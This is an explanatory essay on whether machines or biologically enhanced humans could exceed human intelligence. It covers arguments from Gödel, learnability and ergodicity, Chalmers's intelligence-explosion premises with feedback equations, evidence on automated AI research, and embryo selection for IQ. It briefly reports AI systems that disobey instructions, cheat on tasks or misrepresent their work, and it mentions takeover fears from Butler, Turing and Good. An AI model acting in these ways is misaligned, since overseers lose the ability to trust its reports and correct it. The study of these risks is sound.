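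Turing answered the argument in 1951, ten years before Lucas published it. In his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he accepted that any machine that never makes mistakes will sometimes fail to give an answer where a mathematician would succeed. But mathematicians do make mistakes, and Turing thought that they had to risk this to sometimes find an entirely new method. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so it doesn't limit a machine that guesses, is sometimes wrong and corrects itself. Turing expected that once such machines got started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

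*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) makes a similar point about how mathematicians choose their assumptions. The choice is informal and fallible, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason a machine couldn't make it the same way. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) also describes giving up consistency as the obvious way to avoid this kind of limit, but notes that if human reasoning is both consistent and computable, there is an absolute limit on what it can prove.

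Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose, allowing that the mind might be equivalent to a machine that couldn't fully understand its own workings. Most philosophers and logicians are not convinced by the argument, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), though they disagree about where it goes wrong. Turing's reply doesn't depend on settling that disagreement. He argued that it isn't fair to compare human mathematicians, who make mistakes, with a machine that can't.

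### Learning a mind from examples

A computer that thinks as people do may be possible in principle but impossible to build in a reasonable time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They claim to prove that learning to reproduce it from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast to be feasible as situations become more complex.

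They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect records of what people do in different situations. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and must find a program A of limited length that does slightly better than chance at choosing something a person might do. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s contains the ones that people might show in situation s, the program must satisfy

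Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

where n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If people might do any of two things out of a hundred, chance is 2%, so the program has to do only a little better than 2%. The method doesn't even have to work every time.

The proof is by contradiction. It uses a problem in which someone supplies data and promises that either a short program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable. But if Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could easily tell them apart by running the method on the data and testing the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold,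 and if it kept failing, the second almost certainly would. So Dr Ingenia can't have such a method.

The work needed to solve an intractable problem can grow very quickly with the problem's size. If each extra bit of description doubles the work, going from 20 bits to 60 multiplies it by about a trillion. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems made in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human only until someone tests them properly.

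Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the flaw. In the story about Dr Ingenia, the data record human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including one that scrambles its output with a secret code. Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. Chess players, for example, nearly always keep to the rules. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern of this very broad kind, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns.

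Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same mathematics would imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable. Neural networks succeeded with the photographs partly because their design suited natural images, and a different design might suit human behaviour.

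*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof, published this rebuttal in 2026.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't succeed, not that they will. Guerzhoy adds that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that use language, which would be an almost unbelievable stroke of luck if producing them were intractable. This is a reasonable point, although evolution had a whole planet and billions of years to work with, which engineers don't have.

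### Systems that no model captures

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social world, and they think mathematics can model such systems only partially. More computing power wouldn't help, because nobody would have the right model to run on it.

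Their main technical idea is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over many cases. They borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler starts with $100, and each round multiplies this wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth per round is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so after 100 rounds the average wealth across all possible outcomes is about $13,000. But a gambler who wins half the rounds ends up with 100 × (1.5 × 0.6)⁵⁰ dollars, or about 52 cents. A few enormous winners pull up the average, which is a very poor guide to what will happen to a typical player.

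Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has a similar weakness. Good results on past data guarantee good results on new data only if both come from the same source and the source doesn't change. Human life keeps producing new situations, so they think no amount of training could be enough. They agree that the mind is physical, but say that simulating a brain instead would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could ever measure.

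But a machine may not need a full model of a brain, or of the world, to act intelligently. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the brain can respond suitably to new situations "without any preparation". It does this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, so coping with novelty can't require one. They could reply that brains don't work by running algorithms, but their argument would then depend on that claim, which ergodicity doesn't establish. People also have no guarantee that what they have learned will still apply tomorrow. They get by because the world usually stays similar enough, and a machine could benefit from the same regularity.

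Landgrebe and Smith also argue that leaked answers and faulty questions have inflated the test scores of AI systems. They concede that this doesn't prove their case, and that the systems have made smaller but measurable gains on tests designed to prevent leaks.

### The odds of being human

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that we exist as the kind of observers we are. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) starts from Bostrom's rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some relevant group. An example from the philosopher John Leslie makes the rule plausible. Three people each receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 others each receive one several centuries later. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later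 one, because if everyone with an emerald did so, 5,000 people would win and three would lose.

Applied to all conscious creatures, the rule has an obvious problem. Animals vastly outnumber people, so a random observer would almost certainly not be human. Pereira's solution is to give more weight to larger minds, so that a moment of human experience counts for more than a moment of a mouse's. He then argues as follows:

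1. If people create one AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse, many more will follow.
2. If there are many such AIs, they will account for most of the conscious experience that ever exists.
3. We should expect our own experience to be fairly typical, so they probably don't account for most of it.

He concludes that people probably won't create such an AI. Suppose you think two futures are equally likely. In one, nobody builds a superintelligence, and humans have half of all the experience there ever is. In the other, superintelligent machines dominate, and humans have a thousandth. You are 500 times as likely to find yourself human in the first future, so finding that you are human lowers the probability of the second from 50% to about 0.2%.

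Premise 3 is the weak one because it depends on weighting minds by size, and there is no agreed way to measure the size of a mind. Pereira needs the weighting to keep his reasoning from giving the wrong answer about animals, and an adjustment made to fit that case is poor evidence about machines.

Premise 3 also assumes that Bostrom's rule is the right one. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, you should favour possibilities that contain more observers, or in this case more experience. If the amount of human experience is the same in both futures, the second contains 500 times as much experience overall. The two effects cancel exactly, and the probability returns to 50%. The rival rule also has strange consequences, such as being nearly certain, before anyone has looked, that the universe is enormous. Philosophers haven't agreed on which rule to use.

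Premise 2 could also fail, because it requires the machines to be conscious. Pereira isn't persuaded by Searle's case against conscious computers, but he accepts that his own argument wouldn't apply to machines that aren't conscious.

### Which objections would keep humans in the lead?

If Landgrebe and Smith were right, humanity's position would be fairly safe from machines, at least wherever success depends on dealing with new situations. But people with enhanced brains could still surpass today's humans, because the argument doesn't limit how good a brain can be.

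The other mathematical objections would protect less of humans' lead. Even if learning human behaviour from data were intractable, a machine could outthink people without behaving like them, as chess programs do at chess. If Lucas and Penrose were right, mathematicians could see some truths that ordinary computers could never prove, but computers could still surpass people at everything else. A different kind of machine might also use whatever physics gives the brain this ability.

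If Pereira's argument is right, a superintelligent successor is unlikely, but the argument doesn't show what would prevent one. One possibility he mentions is that humanity destroys itself first.

Kelly's and Deutsch's objections would mostly change how people describe a successor. If Kelly is right, people should call it better at science, strategy and persuasion rather than smarter. If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand anything it discovered. Either way, the successor, rather than humans, could still be making the discoveries and winning the contests.

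## How could people build machines more intelligent than themselves?

People have proposed two main ways for machines to become more intelligent than their makers. Engineers could build a machine that learns, and let it learn more than they know. Or they could build a machine that is good at designing machines, and have it design a better one, which then designs an even better one. Both ideas are older than modern AI, and AI companies are now trying both.

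### Butler, Turing and Good

On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life. He traced watches back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and argued that machines evolve according to their usefulness to people, much as animals evolve by natural selection. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

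He also saw a weakness in the comparison, since machines can't reproduce without human help. Factories already used machinery to make machinery, but he thought machines that could breed by themselves were a very remote prospect. Even so, he ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. Butler added that if people can't do this, they are already slaves.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. He returned to the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. But according to a summary of a letter he sent Darwin that year, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he only wanted the novel's chapter on machines to show how someone can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion.

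Butler's machines improve because people keep choosing the better ones, but Alan Turing proposed a machine that would improve by learning. In a 1951 talk, he suggested starting with a fairly simple machine and giving it to a schoolmaster who knew nothing about how it worked and had two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would record its choices and their results, and would favour whatever had gone well before. Such machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so Turing expected them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his warnings from 1951, that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" even if people could keep the machines subservient by switching them off at the right moments.

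I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine was good enough, people could put it to work designing a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

People usually quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people needed to make, but Good thought it was dangerous and added the condition that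 it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that writers nearly always leave out this condition and the paper's opening sentence, which claims that human survival depends on building such a machine soon.

### How can a maker produce something more intelligent than itself?

Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses people, and people would have to build that machine themselves. This can seem impossible, because you would apparently have to understand how a better mind thinks to design one, and then you could think that way yourself. Good believed that the designers would first need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both.

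Makers don't always need to understand what they make. Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that evolution produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight. The best chess programs can beat the programmers who wrote them.

People could build machines more intelligent than themselves because it is often easier to check an answer than to find one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but most could check with pencil and paper that 89 × 97 works. Someone who can recognise a better result can try many variations and keep the best, without knowing beforehand which will succeed.

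An example in Turing's talk shows how this could work for a machine. He wanted each machine's choices to depend partly on a random string of 0s and 1s. Suppose an engineer steered one machine's development by fixing ten of those digits. About one in 1,024 (2¹⁰) machines with random strings would have the same ten digits by chance. So an engineer who didn't know which digits were best could test a few thousand machines and probably find one just as good.

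However, blind trial and error soon becomes hopeless. With a hundred digits to get right, the engineer would have to test about 10³⁰ machines. Modern AI became practical because engineers have a much faster way to search.

### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights. The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. Suppose we want it to answer 6 when the input is 2. Its error, squared so that it is never negative, is

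E = (2w − 6)²

If w starts at 1, the network answers 2 and the error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error, which is how fast E changes as w changes. Here the slope is 4 × (2w − 6), or −16, so increasing w will reduce the error. Training moves w a small step in that direction:

new w = w − 0.05 × slope

This raises w from 1 to 1.8. The next two steps raise it to 2.28 and about 2.57. It gradually approaches 3, so the network learns to multiply by three without anyone programming that rule.

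A large language model has billions of weights, and a computer can calculate the slope for all of them at once. Engineers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Being able to add helps the model predict the end of a sum, and being able to follow a plot helps it predict the end of a detective story. Training therefore tends to produce both abilities, although no engineer wrote rules for either.

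A model that only learned to imitate text might never do much better than the people who wrote it. Developers therefore add a second stage, called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model marks the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. This method, which is close to Turing's two keys, can make a machine perform better than any human example. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

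Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed", because it mostly comes from repeating one simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a network, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully describe what the whole system does. He calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. So Good was wrong to think that people would have to understand thought before they could build a machine that thinks. But people who build a mind without understanding it may not know everything it can do, or whether it will be docile in the way Good hoped.

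Training also depends on having a good test. According to Pachocki, current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. Running a program can show within seconds whether it works, but nobody has a quick test of whether a government's plan is wise. Training could therefore make a machine far better than people at mathematics and programming while it remains worse than them in other areas.

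### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers, a philosopher, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
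2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't require sudden change.

The equivalence premise rests partly on the same example of evolution. People can plan, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did. Chalmers also argues that a computer could in principle emulate a human brain. Opponents can reply that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

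His extension premise requires AI to come from what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't get a more intelligent child by doing it better. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain would only be more like the original. Machine learning seems extendible, because engineers can improve the learning method or run it for longer. Pachocki supports this view, saying that over periods of several years AI has kept getting more intelligent as developers used larger computers.

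The amplification premise applies Good's argument repeatedly. If people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be able to build one more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers says the argument's most crucial assumption is a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

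He accepts that it could fail. Perhaps more intelligent systems aren't always better designers. Or perhaps a 10% increase in intelligence allows only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would never stop, but they would total only about 21%.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could set back technology, or people could decide not to build such systems or prevent others from building them. Machines might also lack the motive. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for instance by becoming larger. Diminishing returns don't count as a defeater, because the systems would then lack the ability itself. So the argument is about what people and machines will be able to do, and leaves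 open whether they will choose to do it.

Chalmers also answers critics such as Kelly, who deny that intelligence is a single quantity. The argument requires only some ability, G, that helps a system create others with more of G, and a second ability, H, that people care about and that rises along with G. An explosion in G would then bring an explosion in H. For example, G might be programming skill and H might be some kind of reasoning. We have to check case by case whether an ability rises with G, and Chalmers finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would than that the ability to be happy would.

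### An equation for the feedback

A simple equation shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. Let I be the ability of the best AI systems, and suppose that they do the research that improves them. Then

dI/dt = c × I^r

The left side is the speed at which ability improves. The constant c sets the initial speed, and the exponent r determines how much a more able system speeds up further progress. Doubling ability doubles the speed of improvement if r is 1, raises it by about 41% if r is 0.5, and raises it by about 183% if r is 1.5.

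Start with I = 1 and c = 0.5 a year:

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The three cases are almost the same in the first year. After four years, one has quadrupled, one has grown exponentially, and the one with r = 1.5 has diverged, because its solution is I = 1 ÷ (1 − t/4)² and the denominator reaches zero when t = 4.

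Nothing real becomes infinite, and Ord (2026), who studies this equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says he isn't sure that anyone in the field expects it to hold all the way to infinity. The usual view is that it might describe part of the rise in intelligence before the rise reaches some limit.

Ord also finds a flaw in the equation. It assumes that every improvement feeds back into research at once, but in practice developers have to design, train and test a new system first. He calls the time each round takes the generation time. If the case with r = 1.5 moves in yearly steps, with the benefits arriving only at the end of each year, I is about 8.8 after four years. Ord proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, ability can't become infinite by any date, no matter how large the improvement in each round, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.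 *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also makes this delay one of the main quantities in its model, along with how much better AI speeds up research and how much harder each advance makes the next.

The value of r also depends on how we measure ability. Chalmers warns that an argument that works on one scale can fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. If ability doubles every year, r is 1. But if we score ability by the number of doublings, the same progress adds one point a year, and r is 0.

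### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The most common objection is that research gets harder as a field advances. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of computer chips. The density of components on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in abilities such as playing chess.

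The evidence about chips is sound, but it measures only one side of the loop. Ord sets out a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If L stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is always below 1, and growth is slower than exponential. But suppose that AI systems do the research and A is how efficiently they use computing power. With a fixed amount of computing power, doubling A then also doubles L. The exponent on A becomes

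r = 1 + λ − β

Automating research adds λ to the exponent. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1.2, r is 0.5 and progress gradually slows in percentage terms. If β is 0.4 instead, r is 1.3 and progress accelerates. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows that β is above zero, but Thorstad's argument works only if β is larger than λ.

The history of chips suggests that diminishing returns need not stop a feedback loop. Chips doubled in power every two years for forty years, a million-fold improvement, and sustaining that pace took an 18-fold increase in researchers. If research labour had grown in proportion to the power of the chips, the industry would have had far more than it needed. Progress might still not have been explosive, because the industry also needed factories, which take years to build.

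The chess argument depends on which scale is used to measure progress. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving steadily by its rating, but exponentially by this ratio. Neither scale is the correct one for intelligence in general, so slow growth on one of them isn't strong evidence against an intelligence explosion.

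The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a related objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). Suppose a system improves itself forever, but each improvement is half the size of the last. If the first improvement adds half of the system's original ability, the system will never exceed twice that ability. Yampolskiy replied that even if intelligence has a limit, the limit could be far above human intelligence.

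Walsh's example shows that machines could improve themselves endlessly without causing an explosion, but it assumes that returns diminish especially severely. In the equation for dI/dt, ability has no ceiling, however low r is. Even if r is −1, so that doubling the ability halves the speed of improvement, I reaches 3 after eight years and 6 after 35. Diminishing returns like Walsh's would keep machines below people only if the machines' ability levelled off before it reached the human level. The physical limits on computation give no reason to expect that, and nothing about the human level makes it a natural stopping point for machines.

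### How far has the loop gone?

AI systems now do a large part of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

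Based on measurements of its own work, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

When AI takes over part of a project, the gain in speed depends on how long the remaining work takes. If a project consists of tasks done one after another, and AI does 26% of the work instantly while the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 74% of the original time, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to take over at least half the work. If it did 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the project would go only about nine times as fast, because people would still be doing the other 10%. Real research is more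 flexible, since people can change what they work on, but the example shows why slow tasks matter so much.

The systems also have serious weaknesses. Chan and colleagues report that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. But AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. An automated pipeline has come up with an idea, run the experiments and produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

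Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself, using elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI makes research 0.5% more productive, and that a 1% rise in research productivity makes AI 0.8% better. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so an initial improvement of 1% leads to another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, for a total of about 1.67%. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the one before. From existing data, they roughly calculate that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

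Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might become much better at the benchmarks used in AI research without becoming much better at other economically valuable tasks. In Chalmers's terms, G could explode while H increased only a little.

Chan and colleagues agree that the gains haven't yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they expect that full automation could change this. They cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the "returns to research effort" in three areas of AI. Progress accelerates if these returns are above 1 and slows if they are below it, as with the exponent in the equation for dI/dt, though the two quantities are different. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and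 a half.

Those conditions are demanding, and the estimates come from limited data and a simplified model. Even a company with millions of artificial researchers would need computing power for their experiments. According to one analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, software improvements alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Training runs can also take three months or more, which limits how short Ord's generation time can be in practice unless developers can keep improving a model without retraining it.

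Pachocki is more confident. He writes that internal results give him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. He has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but OpenAI has directed its research towards this goal, and outsiders can't check its unpublished results. However, he also says that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right collective choice, and that no company has solved the problems of control well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

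### Overtaking people without an explosion

A machine could become more intelligent than people even if the loop never sustained itself. Suppose that people are at I = 3 in the earlier equation, and that c is again 0.5 a year. Machines starting at 1 would pass them after

- 1.7 years if r is 1.5
- 2.2 years if r is 1
- 2.9 years if r is 0.5
- 4 years if r is 0
- 8 years if r is −1.

When r is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research, and progress continues at the pace of human researchers alone, but machines still become more intelligent than people. Diminishing returns can delay this by years or decades, but they prevent it only if progress stops before machines reach the human level.

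So only the first two of Chalmers's premises matter for whether humans remain the most intelligent species. The amplification premise affects how far ahead the machines would get and how long people would have to respond.

Chess programs overtook people without an intelligence explosion, since none of the programs designed the next. Human programmers improved them for more than forty years, on faster and faster computers, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

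## Could biology produce a species more intelligent than humans?

People could also try to make a more intelligent successor from living brains. Cognitive enhancement means raising the mental abilities of biological humans, and companies already sell one form of it, embryo selection. More ambitious proposals include breeding several generations in a laboratory, rewriting genes, connecting brains to electronics and copying a brain into a computer.

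### Choosing an embryo

Embryo selection adds a few steps to ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

1. A woman takes hormones that ripen several eggs at once, and a doctor collects and fertilises them.
2. The embryos grow for five or six days. An embryologist then takes a few cells from the outer layer of each one, which would become the placenta.
3. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells.
4. A company calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.
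5. The parents choose an embryo, and the clinic transfers it to the womb and freezes the rest.

The effects in step 4 come from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. If people average 0.1 IQ points more for each copy of a variant, an embryo with two copies gets 0.2 points for it.

As The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, the benefit depends on how much children of the same parents differ genetically and how well the score predicts those differences. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain is

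gain = r × σ/√2 × E(n)

Here r is the score's correlation with the trait, and σ is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. The √2 is there because the genetic variance among children of the same parents is about half that of the whole population, and standard deviation is the square root of variance. E(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for ten draws.

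Suppose that a score explains 5% of the differences in IQ, so r² = 0.05 and r is about 0.22. With ten embryos, the gain is 0.22 × 10.6 × 1.54, or about 3.6 points. Better scores and more embryos both help:

| Embryos | r² = 0.05 | r² = 0.19 | r² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 18.8 |

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60%, and most couples have far fewer than a hundred. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine warns in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) that many IVF cycles yield too few embryos for ranking to make much difference, and that the preferred embryo may not implant. If the best of ten does not implant, the second best gives a gain of about 4.6 points in the middle column rather than 7.1.

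The two best-known estimates differ mainly in how good they assume the score to be. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates what selection could achieve with much better scores than existed then, and its figure of 11.5 points from ten embryos matches the last column. Even so, Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over the following 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) uses the scores of the time and estimates a gain of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. It also reports on 28 large families with grown children, in which the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families.

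### How good are the scores?

A genetic score that predicts intelligence well among strangers may predict it much less well among siblings. One reason, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, is that people with similar DNA also tend to live in the same regions and have similar incomes. A variant that is common in a prosperous region will therefore appear to raise test results even if it does nothing to the brain. Another reason is that parents' genes affect the home they provide. Siblings mostly share that home, so neither kind of association helps to tell one embryo from another.

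Emily Merchant of UC Davis points out that a recent genetic score explains about 15% of the differences in educational attainment among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. That reduces the correlation, r, by 42%, and a similar reduction for IQ would cut the gain of 3.6 points to about 2.1. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* compared children with their parents in 4,968 British families. Genetic scores for cognitive performance still predicted IQ after the researchers accounted for the parents' genes, but less strongly.

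Companies now claim to do much better. In September 2026 the US startup Nucleus Genomics launched a set of genetic models called Vitruvian, and its founder advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Few parents would otherwise have chosen the lowest, so an average embryo is a fairer comparison. The company puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

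Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings. Putting r² = 0.19 into the formula gives 7.1 and 5.4 points, so the company's arithmetic is correct, but the 19% is disputed. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a research database, using a 13-question reasoning test. Such a short test is imprecise, so the company adjusted the figure upwards to estimate how much the score would explain if the test had no measurement error.

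The adjustment is standard, but it matters. Another commercial score correlated with the same test at 0.36 within families, and at 0.46 after a similar adjustment. With ten embryos, that raises the figure from 5.8 points to 7.4. The adjusted figure is the better guide to a child's real ability if the short test measures general intelligence, rather than just skill with words and numbers. The score's developers keep the details of how they built it secret, so outsiders can't check its accuracy. The score also kept only 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans.

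Independent geneticists mostly accept that these scores capture some real effects of DNA on cognitive ability. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided over selling them to parents. Professional bodies are more strongly opposed. ESHRE, the European society for fertility medicine, considers predictions for individuals highly unreliable because the range of likely outcomes is so wide. ASRM calls polygenic screening for disease "nascent and unproven" and rules out using it to select for intelligence. The US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick out the embryo that would be smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

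The watchdog's objection holds even if the company's figures are correct. Suppose siblings' IQs vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos adds about 7 points on average, but factors the score doesn't capture still cause IQ to vary with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. The chosen child would have roughly a one in four chance of an IQ below the average for all ten.

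No one has measured the gain directly. *Foretelling the Future* notes that most of the evidence about polygenic screening comes from modelling rather than from children born after it. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, there were only hundreds of these children worldwide in 2025, and the oldest known were little more than five years old. If the companies have reported their results accurately, a gain of five IQ points from choosing among five embryos is a reasonable estimate for parents of European ancestry.

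Better scores won't change this much. Nucleus says it already captures about 62% of the effect of common genetic variants. If so, a perfect score of the same type would raise the gain from ten embryos to about 9 points, which is also the upper bound that *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated from data available in 2016 and 2017. Rare variants could raise the gain further.

If every child in a country came from the best of ten embryos and average IQ rose by 7 points as a result, the share of people with an IQ above 145 on today's scale would roughly quadruple, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 180. That might matter a lot for science. But average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century without any selection, and people born in 1990 are not usually considered a more intelligent species than their grandparents.

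### Several generations in a dish

Embryo selection would be far more powerful if it could be repeated quickly. Shulman and Bostrom discuss doing this with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. A laboratory would pick the best embryos from several couples, turn cells from those embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine these to make the next generation of embryos, and choose again. The embryos would not have to grow into adults between rounds, so if each round took six months, five rounds would take two and a half years, compared with about 125 years for five ordinary human generations.

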